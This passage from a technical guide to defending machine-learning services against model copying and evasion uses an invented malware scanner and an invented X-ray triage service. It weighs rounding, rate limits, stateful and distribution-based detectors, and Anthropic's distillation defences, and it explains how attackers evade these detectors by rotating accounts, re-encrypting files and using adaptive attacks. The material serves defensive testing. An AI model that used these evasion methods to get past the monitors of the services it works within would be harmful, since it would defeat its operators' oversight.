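Cleaning can also harm honest clients. Blurring an X-ray could erase the edge of a collapsed lung, which may be only a faint line. For the scanner, stripping unused space from a file is safer because the program runs without it. This would remove simple padding and force the attacker to hide content in parts of the file that look used.

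### Fewer digits

The remaining remedies are meant to make copying harder by reducing what each answer reveals. The mildest is to round the scores. The attacker recovered the toy model's exact weights from the scores 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775. If the scores were rounded to two decimals, the attacker would get slightly wrong weights.

| Input | Rounded score | Log-odds | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
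| (0, 0) | 0.62 | 0.49 | b = 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | 2.44 | w₁ = 1.95 |
| (0, 1) | 0.38 | −0.49 | w₂ = −0.98 |

The copy has weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49, all roughly 2% too small. Because the three values shrank by about the same proportion, the boundary between the two labels hardly moved. Rounding to one decimal would give weights of about (1.79, −0.81), a visibly worse copy but still a usable starting point.

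The attacker can also recover the missing digits with more queries. They vary an input until the rounded score changes from 0.62 to 0.63, where the true score must be 0.625. Each further query halves the uncertainty about where the change happens, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

Rounding the scores blocks attacks that need extremely precise ones, such as the exact recovery of neural networks, and has almost no effect on honest clients, so the scanner's owner should probably do it. But it won't achieve F2 or F3. Liang and colleagues found that even very coarse rounding barely hindered copies trained on thousands of answers.

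### Top label only

Removing the scores altogether has a larger but less predictable effect. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy simple models from labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Atli and colleagues found that the accuracy of their copies, relative to the originals, fell by 6 to 36 percentage points.

The X-ray service already returns only "urgent" or "routine", so clinicians can't see which images within each group are more pressing. Suppose five urgent images are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. If the patient with a collapsed lung is last in line, the radiologist reaches that image after 20 minutes. If the radiologist had seen a score of 0.98 for that image and around 0.6 for the others, they would have read it first. Among the routine images, one that scored 0.49 waits up to 24 hours, as does one that scored 0.01. A hospital short of staff at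 night also can't raise the threshold to suit its workload.

Preventing copying is a poor reason to impose this burden, because the hospital in X2 already has radiology reports that are better than the service's answers. X1 is the stronger reason, because scores would let the employee see whether a change was helping before the priority flipped. In the experiments by Juuti and colleagues, searches guided by substitute models needed an average of 28 to 107 queries per success, within the employee's 200 images.

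One compromise is to sort the reading list by score without showing the scores. The radiologist then starts with the most urgent image, and an employee who can see the list learns only how each image ranks against the others waiting at the time. Tests of X1 would have to give the attacker that ranking.

The scanner has less room for compromise, because F2 requires it to keep returning scores.

### Deliberately perturbed scores

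The owner can instead return slightly wrong scores. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as making copies disagree with the original as much as possible, while keeping the average change to honest clients' answers below a set limit. But an attacker can send ordinary files, and if the service can't tell those queries from an honest client's, the attacker also gets nearly correct answers.

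Random noise is easy to average out. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces that to 0.005, which is about as precise as rounding to two decimals. Those 100 queries cost ten cents on the scanner. If the owner returns the same noise whenever the same file arrives, the attacker can append a different unused byte each time to get new noise.

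More elaborate methods perturb the scores in whatever way would most mislead a model trained to copy them. If the perturbation never changes the label, an attacker who knows about it can discard the scores and train on the labels, so it protects no better than returning only labels. Changing labels gives some honest clients wrong decisions. A film recommendation service might accept that, but a deliberately wrong triage priority could injure a patient.

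### Withholding reasoning and explanations

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Training a copy on those steps can teach it how to reach the answer as well as what the answer is. A provider can hide these steps or show only a summary. A client can still ask the model to justify its answer, though the justification may differ from the steps that produced it.

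Neither invented service uses a language model, but both might offer explanations, which raise the same problem. Suppose the toy scanner reports how strongly each feature affects the score. For a logistic model, those effects are

∂s/∂x = s(1 − s) · w

For the input (0, 0), the score is 0.6225, so s(1 − s) is 0.235 and the reported effects are 0.470 and −0.235. Dividing by 0.235 gives the weights 2 and −1, and the score gives the bias. This recovers the whole model with one query, whereas using scores alone took three. One query would also be enough for a model with 10,000 features.

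Explanations don't reveal larger models as completely, but Duddu and colleagues report that explanations make these models easier to copy too. One study they cite used explanations that showed the smallest change to an input that would produce a different answer. Copying the model accurately took fewer queries with these explanations than with ordinary answers. Explanations also help attackers craft adversarial examples.

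Withholding explanations makes false alarms harder for honest clients to resolve. Hospital IT staff who see that a file was held for a suspicious macro can release a false alarm within a minute, but if they see only "malicious", a referral letter may be left waiting. The owner could give explanations only for held files and only to verified hospitals, since strangers with new accounts need them less.

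### Watermarks and ownership tests

The owner may also want to prove afterwards that somebody copied the model. A watermark is a set of unusual inputs with chosen answers that the owner adds to the training data. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers to those inputs, that is evidence of copying. Fingerprinting needs no retraining, because the owner compares how the two models behave on selected inputs, such as adversarial examples that fool the original, or looks for signs that both were trained on the same data.

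Neither prevents copying, so neither can satisfy F2 or X2, which limit the copy an adversary can build. They help only against someone who offers the copy openly, because the owner must be able to query it.

The reliability of the evidence depends on how often an independent scanner would match by chance. Suppose it has a 50% chance of matching each unusual input. With 20 inputs, it would match at least 14 about 6% of the time, which is too often to support an accusation. With 100 inputs, it would match at least 70 only about once in 25,000 times. The real chance may not be 50%, and models trained on the same public malware tend to make similar mistakes, so the owner should first measure the match rate on several independently trained scanners. Duddu and colleagues also warn that a dishonest accuser can construct a test that an independent model will fail.

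Watermarks can get lost in several ways. Someone who copies the scanner through its API may never send the unusual inputs, so the copy may never learn the answers to them. The thief can also alter the copy to hide its origin, and a rival who retrains the copy on new malware every month might erase the watermark unintentionally.

The owner can put the mark in the API's answers to make sure it reaches the copy. *Careful What You Wish For* mentions a technique that changes up to 0.5% of answers. If those changes flipped the label, the scanner would return up to 50,000 wrong labels a day and the X-ray service up to 30 wrong priorities, which is unacceptable for either service. Changing only the scores would be safer, but a thief who trains only on labels would avoid the mark.

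### How the remedies interact

*Careful What You Wish For* tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. The researchers trained classifiers to read house numbers from street photographs, then copied them by sending them unrelated images and training new models on the returned scores. Of the adversarially trained models, the one in the second row below showed the largest effect at 15,000 queries.

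| Original model | Copy's accuracy, 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 76.3% | 85.7% |

Fidelity followed the same pattern. The advantage nearly disappeared at 50,000 queries, so it matters more for an attacker with a small query budget than for one with the five million queries in F2.

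The experiment's results may not apply to stronger adversarial training. The researchers crafted adversarial examples in advance and added them to the training set, rather than finding new worst cases as the model changed. Their defended models were slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one, unlike those in Bunzel's comparison.

Copies of the defended models also resisted adversarial examples better than copies of the undefended one. For F2, this means a rival could get some of the benefit of the owner's expensive training. But the researchers crafted the test examples against the originals, not the copies. An attack aimed directly at a copy might succeed more often, so the copies probably inherited less robustness than the results suggest.

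Duddu and colleagues collected many such side effects. The ones that matter most here are:

- Adversarial training makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. For the X-ray service, that record is a patient's image.
- Adversarially trained models protect rare classes less well. Collapsed lungs may be rare in the training data, so an average robustness figure could hide poor protection for the patients X1 is about.
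- Fingerprints made from adversarial examples work less well on robust models. On the other hand, adversarial training can make false ownership claims harder.
- Most watermarks rely on the model memorising odd training examples, which is how poisoning works too. A defence that removes outliers from the training data might therefore remove the watermark.
- Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide the influence of individual records, often makes evasion easier, although one study found that suitable settings can avoid this.

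According to the survey, defences change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, and other attacks exploit the same properties. This explanation correctly predicted most of the published results, but many combinations of defence and attack remain untested, including the effect of watermarks on evasion. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such combinations, could save the owner some work. After adding any remedy, the owner should rerun the tests for every requirement, including those the remedy was not meant to affect.

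The table leaves out X3, because flooding the service doesn't depend on what the model computes.

| Remedy | Requirement served | Cost to honest clients | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | F1, X1 | Lower ordinary accuracy, by 8 to 17 points on average in image benchmarks | Covers only the kinds of change used in training; may make copying easier |
| Randomised smoothing | X1; too expensive for F1 | Lower accuracy and thousands of model runs per input | Guarantees a stable answer within a radius, not a correct one |
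| Input cleaning | F1, X1 | May erase faint but important detail | Attackers who know the method can work around it |
| Fewer digits | F2, F3 | Almost none | Extra queries recover the digits; trained copies barely suffer |
| Top label only | F3, X1; conflicts with F2's promise of scores | Clients can't rank cases or choose their own threshold | Copying from labels still works, with more queries |
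| Perturbed scores | F2, F3 | Misleading scores, and wrong decisions if labels change | Averaging removes random noise; attackers can fall back on labels |
| Withholding reasoning and explanations | F1, F2, F3 | Staff take longer to check a decision | Answers alone still allow copying |
| Watermarks and ownership tests | Support F2 and X2 after the fact | Some lost accuracy, or deliberately wrong answers | Don't prevent copying; a thief can remove the mark or keep the copy private |

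## Remedies in the service around the model

The owner of the file scanner can keep the same model and change who may query it, how quickly answers come back and what else happens before a file reaches an inbox. Raff and colleagues recommend considering such changes before building a robust model. They treat robustness as a property of the model and security as a property of the whole process around it, including maintenance, validation and deployment. For each attack, they advise asking whether a tool from outside machine learning already deals with it. Cryptographic signatures, for example, can protect training data from tampering.

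Signatures also suit X1, the requirement about a hospital employee who alters an image. If each X-ray machine signs its images, changing a single pixel invalidates the signature, and the service can mark that image urgent without running the model. The employee would then have to change what the machine captures, for instance by placing an object on the patient's chest. Some older machines can't sign images. If 5% of images lacked a signature for innocent reasons, marking them all urgent would use up about half of the 10% of false "urgent" priorities that X1 allows.

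### Identity, rate limits and prices

Suppose the scanner's owner starts checking company registrations and identity documents, which raises the price of a replacement account from $2 to $50. If the owner closes accounts after 20 flagged files, the direct-query attack from the earlier estimate would cost about $5,100 per success instead of $304. The cost per success would reach the $200,000 that F1 implies only if a false identity cost about $2,000, and even that would hardly affect transfer attacks.

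Identity checks are still useful because they let the owner treat customers differently. A verified hospital can have scores and explanations from its first day, while a new private account gets only labels. Since F2 entitles honest clients to scores, the owner would have to verify anyone who asks for them. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

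Rate limits are less effective than they seem. The rival in F2 sends five million queries in 90 days, or about 55,600 a day, and can split them among as many accounts as it needs.

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 files | 112 | $224 |
| 100 files | 556 | $1,112 |
| 10 files | 5,556 | $11,112 |

The limit would have to be below about 111 files a day to make the rival need more than the 500 accounts that F2 allows. That is less than a quarter of what the average customer sends.

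The distillation campaigns against Claude also sent few requests per account. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. The later campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the subject of Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), averaged about 26 per account per day. Spreading requests this way takes little skill, since *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites public gateway software with a mode that rotates through several access keys.

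A limit works much better against X3, where an intruder uses one hospital's stolen login to flood the X-ray service. The owner can reserve computing capacity for each hospital and put anything beyond, say, 300 images a day in a separate queue. The flood then delays only the hospital whose login the intruder stole, and the owner has time to phone it.

Price is a weak control, since charging ten times as much per query added only $36 to the cost of a successful attack. A refundable deposit would be stronger. At $100 per account, the 100 accounts in F1 would tie up the attacker's entire $10,000, while honest customers would get their money back when they left. But the owner could keep a deposit only after proving misuse, so an undetected attacker would also get the money back.

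### Delayed and batched answers

A search by direct queries uses each answer to choose the next query. If 2,000 queries had to follow one another and each answer took 30 minutes, the search would last about 42 days, longer than the 30 days in F1. But an attacker can send many queries at once. HopSkipJump tests several random changes around the same point, and these don't depend on one another. If the attacker sent the 2,000 queries in 40 rounds of 50, the search would take 20 hours.

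If the owner returns answers once a day instead, the attacker gets 30 rounds in 30 days. Opening more accounts gives the attacker more queries per round but no extra rounds, so this is one of the few limits an attacker can't easily get around by spending money. Daily answers don't protect against a rival who chose all the files in advance.

Hospitals can't wait a day for their email, so the owner could batch answers only for accounts that don't protect a live mail system. The X-ray service can't delay its answers at all, because hospitals pay for fast answers.

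### A second signal and human review

The scanner could also run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch whether it starts encrypting the disk. Suppose an attacker's file has a 50% chance of fooling the model, and the isolated run misses 10% of ransomware. If the two checks fail independently, the attacker's chance of getting past both is 5%. But ransomware can check whether it is on a test machine and stay idle if so. If that raised the miss rate to 80%, the attacker's chance would be 40%, not much lower than the 50% against the model alone. An owner should therefore measure the second check's miss rate on files that got past the first.

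Running all 10 million files for one minute each would keep about 6,900 computers busy around the clock. Running the most doubtful 1% would take about 70.

People can check far fewer files than automated checks can. An analyst who spends five minutes on each file gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so the owner should save human review for files on which the automated checks give conflicting results.

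At the X-ray service, radiologists already read every image, but perhaps too late. A low oxygen reading from the bedside monitor could move a patient's image to the urgent list regardless of the model's output. The employee in X1 would then have to falsify that reading as well. A small collapse may not lower the patient's oxygen, so this signal would catch only some cases.

### Whether reconnaissance stands out

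Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders have neglected the stage at which an attacker is most visible. Before submitting the harmful input, the attacker has to learn how the model behaves, and the queries needed for this look different from ordinary use. In the hospital attack they examined, even an employee's request for access to the detection model would be unusual. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox instead either filter out adversarial inputs or improve the model's answers to them.

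They blame this on how researchers judge defences. Reviewers will reject a defence if an attacker who knows about it could get around it, even if it would expose most attacks in practice. In ordinary computer security, a measure that only slows attackers down is still worth having because it gives staff time to react.

Eykholt and colleagues call reconnaissance a necessary step in every evasion attack. Even if that is true, an attacker with a public substitute does most of it on the substitute, where the owner can't see it. Eykholt and colleagues also concede that their detection techniques may not suit every application. The scanner is a hard case because its honest customers send malware automatically all day.

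### Stateful detection

Stateful detection looks for an attack in a series of queries, since each query alone may look harmless. For the scanner, it could work as follows.

1. The service cuts each file into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number, called a hash. It keeps the 50 lowest numbers as the file's fingerprint. Two nearly identical files will share most of them.
2. It stores the fingerprint with the account, the time and the label. At 8 bytes per number, 10 million files take up 4 GB a day.
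3. It compares each new fingerprint with those from the past 30 days, across all accounts, and counts the shared numbers.
4. If a file shares at least 30 of the 50 numbers with more than 20 earlier files, the service treats them as one series and acts.

An attacker who appends a little padding to the same ransomware 2,000 times would soon cross that threshold. An attacker who knows the rule can encrypt the program differently each time, so that few pieces match. The owner can respond by making the fingerprint from the features the model uses, but the attacker can then take larger steps between queries, which makes the search cruder but doesn't end it. Waiting 30 days between queries would also avoid detection, but F1's time limit rules that out.

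Honest customers also submit series of similar files. Hospitals submit thousands of letters made from the same template, and one criminal mailing can reach hundreds of hospitals in slightly different versions. A series in which some files are labeled "malicious" and others "harmless" is a stronger sign of an attack, because a search along the decision boundary produces this mix.

The service can then act on the file rather than the account. It could hold any file the model labels harmless that closely matches a recent malicious one, and run it on an isolated computer. This would delay an honest customer by a few minutes but could deny an attacker the result of the whole search. An attacker could abuse the rule by wrapping malware in a hospital's letter template so that the hospital's real letters match it, which is another reason to hold files briefly rather than delete them.

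### Detecting extraction from the mix of queries

Someone copying the scanner for commercial use sends varied files, so checking for near-duplicates won't reveal the attack, but checking the overall mix of queries might. PRADA, an early detector designed for image models in 2019, checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow the bell-shaped curve expected of honest use.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, apply a simpler test to language models. Software first converts each query into a list of numbers, such that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with an equally large sample of past honest ones:

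MMD² = W + R − 2C

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. W is the average similarity between two queries in the window, R is the average between two queries in the past sample, and C is the average between a query in the window and one in the past sample. If the window is ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal, so W + R − 2C is close to zero, for example 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If the window consists of repetitive medical questions, the result might be 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6.

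The method sets its alarm threshold by comparing honest samples with one another and taking the value that 95% of the comparisons stay below, so it needs no examples of attacks. In the experiments, it raised false alarms far less often than the expected 5%, probably because each score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and honest queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text from Wikipedia. The honest queries included chat messages, news articles and film reviews. The table compares the detector with two others that they adapted to the same conditions. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of past traffic.

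| Share of attack queries in the window | MMD alarms | Mahalanobis alarms | PRADA alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

In a separate test that kept closer to PRADA's original design, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. This result is only weak evidence of how well PRADA works on images.

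The new detector has several weaknesses, most of which Liu and colleagues measured. In a test on windows in which 5% of queries were hostile, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. It also depends on a history of honest queries. When attackers had supplied 5% of that history, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

An attacker who chose queries to resemble honest traffic lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues tried this with one extraction method on one task, judging film reviews, and expect that stronger attackers could do better. The whole evaluation used stored queries, not live traffic.

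The main obstacle for the scanner is that attack files make up a very small share of its traffic. The attacker in F1 sends about 0.3% of the day's files and the rival in F2 about 0.6%, well below the 5% at which the detector missed two in five attacks. Dividing 10 million files into windows of 1,500 would also produce about 20 false alarms a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window. The owner would first have to group accounts so that the hostile ones make up a large share of one group.

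The hospital in X2 would escape any such detector because it sends only its ordinary images. It is an attacker because of how it uses the answers, which can't be detected from its queries.

### Linking accounts

Providers usually first group accounts by payment details, network addresses and devices. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that a determined attacker can hide all of these, and tests detection from the queries alone. A monitor that analysed queries across accounts caught 86% to 100% of the weeks in which a campaign was running, with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that analysed one account at a time caught almost none. These campaigns sent queries that resembled a dataset, from accounts whose query volume matched that of ordinary users.

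The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, which isn't necessarily extraction. A customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks the same as someone distilling it. Honest traffic is also somewhat coordinated, and the amount of coordination doubled between two periods of the same log. The release of a popular program could make thousands of honest accounts send similar files to the scanner in one week.

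Request timing can also help identify a distilling account. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a simulated distilling account with a heavy legitimate user of a language model. Both have four or five sessions a day with 25 to 33 requests each, so volume barely separates them. But the distilling account waits about 3 seconds between requests, varying by 8 seconds, while the legitimate user waits 12 seconds, varying by 45. The distilling account also sends 95% of its requests through the API, compared with 25% for the legitimate user. These differences would not help the scanner's owner much, because a hospital's mail server also sends its requests automatically. The simulated distilling accounts also begin with a period of innocent traffic, which weakens any rule that trusts older accounts.

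### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes a combination of such measures. They mainly protect Claude's intermediate reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for training a copy.

Some of the measures restrict where that reasoning can be used. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer edit certain parts of an earlier conversation with two of the newest models. Older models with weaker protections can't read the newer ones' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning from it.

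A two-stage classifier looks for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains how two stages work in a different safeguard, against prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. The first classifier uses little compute and screens all traffic. It passes what it flags to a second, more accurate classifier that uses more compute, and the service blocks a request only if the second confirms the flag. If the first wrongly flagged 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the service would block 0.1% of honest requests.

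Anthropic also bans accounts, caps usage and charges for some blocked requests, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports. The charges began on 24 September and apply to legitimate users too, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A similar charge would work badly for the scanner, because hospitals would pay extra whenever somebody sent them malware.

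Anthropic says that distillers now extract 90% to 99% less reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic also says that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

All these figures come from Anthropic, and KultureGeek notes that they aren't an independent audit. They also measure only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform. The attackers may have moved to other providers or settled for final answers, and a campaign that Anthropic never noticed presumably wouldn't appear in the totals from before or after the new measures. Anthropic already had tools for detecting coordinated accounts in February, and the largest campaigns it has reported came afterwards. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits it doesn't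 know how long the new measures will remain effective.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% could still be too high in other settings. If it applied to each of the scanner's files, the service would wrongly block about 10,000 files a day, ten times the limit in F1.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 20 of the scanner's 20,000 accounts are hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile accounts and 0.1% of honest ones. It then flags 18 hostile accounts and about 20 of the 19,980 honest ones, so fewer than half of the flagged accounts are hostile.

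| Detector | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 2% false alarms | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.1% false alarms, plus a second signal | 14 | 1 | 94% |

The second signal in the last row confirms 80% of the hostile accounts and 5% of the honest ones. The improvement depends on the two signals failing independently. If the first detector flags a hospital for sending many similar malicious files, and the second flags accounts that send a lot of malware, both will wrongly flag the same hospital.

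Repeating the test lowers the share of flagged accounts that are hostile. If the detector runs every week and flags a different 20 honest accounts each time, it will have flagged about 1,040 honest accounts by the end of the year, while the number of hostile accounts may not have grown.

At 47%, a response makes sense only if it harms an honest customer less than it hinders an attacker. Having a person investigate meets this condition, since 38 accounts at half an hour each take only 19 hours. Running an account's files on an isolated computer also meets it, and does so without alerting an attacker. The owner could withhold scores from a flagged private account until the customer proves who they are, and suspend the account if they don't respond.

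Suspending a hospital's access to the scanner fails the test, because its mail server would then have to deliver every file unchecked or hold every file back. If it delivers them, only the antivirus software and the staff are left to stop ransomware. If it holds them, referral letters and test results stop arriving. An extortionist could deliberately cause the suspension by emailing the hospital hundreds of variants of one program, which its mail server would submit to the scanner. The owner should keep answering a verified hospital's queries and phone its IT department, as X3 already requires for the X-ray service.

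### Logs that allow reconstruction

Some attacks will succeed without raising an alarm, so the owner needs a log to investigate them afterwards. For each query, the log should record the account, the time, the file's fingerprint, the answer and the model version. When a hospital reports an infection, the owner can compute the ransomware's fingerprint and search the log for earlier files that resemble it. A thousand close variants from 40 accounts in the preceding month would suggest that the attacker had repeatedly queried the scanner to find a version it would miss. A single match would suggest that the attacker prepared the file elsewhere or got lucky. The log search also shows which other hospitals received a version that the scanner labelled harmless, so the owner can warn them.

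The log has to cover at least the length of the longest attack in the requirements. For the scanner that is the 90 days in F2, so the fingerprints take about 360 GB at 4 GB a day. Storing fingerprints instead of whole files also keeps most of the hospitals' letters out of the log. X2 covers a full year, but the X-ray service's images and priorities are already in the patient records, so its owner mainly needs to record which login sent each image and which version of the model ranked it.

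## Testing whether a requirement is met

F1 allows an attacker with $10,000 at most a 5% chance of getting a given ransomware program labelled harmless. The owner can find out whether the scanner meets F1 only by having people attack it. A careless test usually makes the scanner look more secure than it is, because an attack can fail when the tester makes a mistake as well as when the defence is good.

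### The order of work

1. Fix the requirement and the adversary before testing. The owner writes down the programs to disguise, the attacker's budget, the number of campaigns and the result that counts as a pass. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Only a small fraction defined an adversary model, and some of those then ran experiments that didn't match it.

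2. Test the whole service as well as the model alone. Fooling Gmail's file-type model wasn't enough for Nasr and colleagues to get malware delivered. Gmail blocked any attachment whose name ended in .exe before it reached the model, and seemed to send names ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner. The researchers had to remove the ending, which might stop the victim's computer from opening the file. A test of the model alone can also miss weaknesses. If the scanner gave up on very large files and labelled them harmless, only a test of the whole service would reveal it.

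3. Begin with simple attacks, such as padding, packing and published tools used as they are. They cost little, and if they succeed, the owner can stop and fix the problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that many defences have fallen to existing attacks that nobody had modified. Even the scrambled model that Google deployed in Gmail made mistakes when Nasr and colleagues changed enough bytes at random.

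4. Add adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence. They ask which part of the service stopped the simple attacks and what would get around it. If the scanner holds back files that resemble a recent malicious one, for example, the testers try changes large enough to remove the resemblance.

5. Record the queries, flagged queries, accounts, money and time that each campaign used, including those that failed. For extraction, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity and how often adversarial examples transfer from it. The record should also name any public model from which the copy started, since that can give the attacker a head start.

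6. Measure the harm to honest clients in the same run, with the same version and settings. Otherwise the owner could test attacks with a strict threshold and false alarms with a lenient one. When Nasr and colleagues trained the file-type model to resist changes of ten bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. Training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%.

7. Retest after each change to the model, the answer format or the access rules. Even ordinary updates can make a model easier or harder to copy, as Liang and colleagues found.

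A malware scanner changes too often for a full test of every version. Before each release, the owner can instead replay every attack that has ever succeeded. The full test can then run on a schedule and whenever the answer format or access changes. A successful replay is a good reason to stop the release, but the owner learns little if every replay fails, because the testers made those attacks for older versions.

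### Giving testers more than the attacker has

The attacker in F1 doesn't have the scanner's weights, but the owner may give them to the testers. With the weights, a search that might take a month through the API could take an afternoon.

The result is also conservative because, as Carlini and colleagues note, robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. If the scanner meets the 5% limit against well-informed testers, it should also meet F1. If it fails, the owner doesn't know whether F1's attacker would succeed and needs a second test with realistic access.

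This reasoning holds only if the testers also try everything the weaker attacker could do. If a defence masks the gradients, a tester who relies only on gradients may do worse than an attacker who sees only labels.

The owner should report the two results separately because they can differ greatly. In the hospital attack that Eykholt and colleagues examined, an employee disguises one improper request for records by adding extra requests. When the employee knew about every access in the hospital, all the extra requests escaped detection. When the employee had only partial knowledge, 25% did. The success rate for the improper request itself fell much less, from 77% to 70%.

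For transfer attacks, "realistic" needs a more precise description, because a real attacker usually doesn't know which of the eight cases that Alecci and colleagues tested applies. Testers should therefore try several substitute models and report how closely each matches the target, rather than give one average.

Testers don't need to know every secret a defence relies on. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a secret if the owner can easily replace it and nobody can work it out from queries. An encryption key can meet both conditions. A model's weights are a worse secret, because the model's answers reveal something about them and replacing them means retraining. This is a good reason to run the full-knowledge test even though F1 doesn't require it.

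### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and their results have often been wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists some early failures, in which attackers who knew the defence evaded ten detection methods and then defeated seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of published defences that have been defeated at over 50.

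One explanation was that researchers had tested their defences only against standard attacks. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Almost all the defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, but the tests were incomplete. Many reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the output change so erratically that gradients were useless, but the adversarial examples still existed.

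The successful attacks on the thirteen defences were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried, and used only known tools. However, no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. An owner therefore can't replace skilled testers with a standard software package.

These results don't show that the thirteen defences would fail F1. Their authors had claimed robustness against attackers who have the model's weights, which F1's attacker lacks. Tramèr and colleagues also accept that some of the ideas behind the defences may have merit.

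The same problem appears in newer work on detection and privacy:

- Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, re-tested the extraction detector PRADA, which needs about 100 queries from a client before it can judge them. Sending queries from many accounts in turn reduced detection to zero. Combining all accounts' queries didn't solve the problem either, because the attacker could mix in ordinary traffic.
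- *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight, a stateful detector, caught none of the runs of an attack adapted to it.
- *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-tested defences against attacks that reconstruct training data. Simple adaptations recovered substantially more data, so some of the apparent privacy had come from testing with fixed attacks.

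Language-model safeguards show the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not be considered robust.

Some recent claims have not yet had that kind of scrutiny. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector and reports that an existing adaptive attack could get past it only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar noise. That may be true, but the evidence comes from an attack designed for earlier detectors. Even if it is true for images, it would not reassure the scanner's owner much, because nobody looks at the noise in a file.

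Researchers choose which defences to re-test and may prefer those that look weak, so the share broken in such studies probably overstates the share of all defences that would break if re-tested. Untested defences still don't deserve much confidence. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones. The owner should choose testers who gain nothing if the defence passes, and pay them the same whether or not they break it.

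### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero. The highest value that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the equation needs a second term for the chance of exactly one success:

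(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%, so after a single success the owner could not claim that the rate is at most 1%, even though the observed rate is 0.33%.

The limits in F1 and in the X-ray service's evasion requirement, X1, apply to whole campaigns, so one attempt means one full campaign, not one file or image. The table shows how many campaigns the owner needs in order to confirm each limit with 95% confidence.

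| Limit | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
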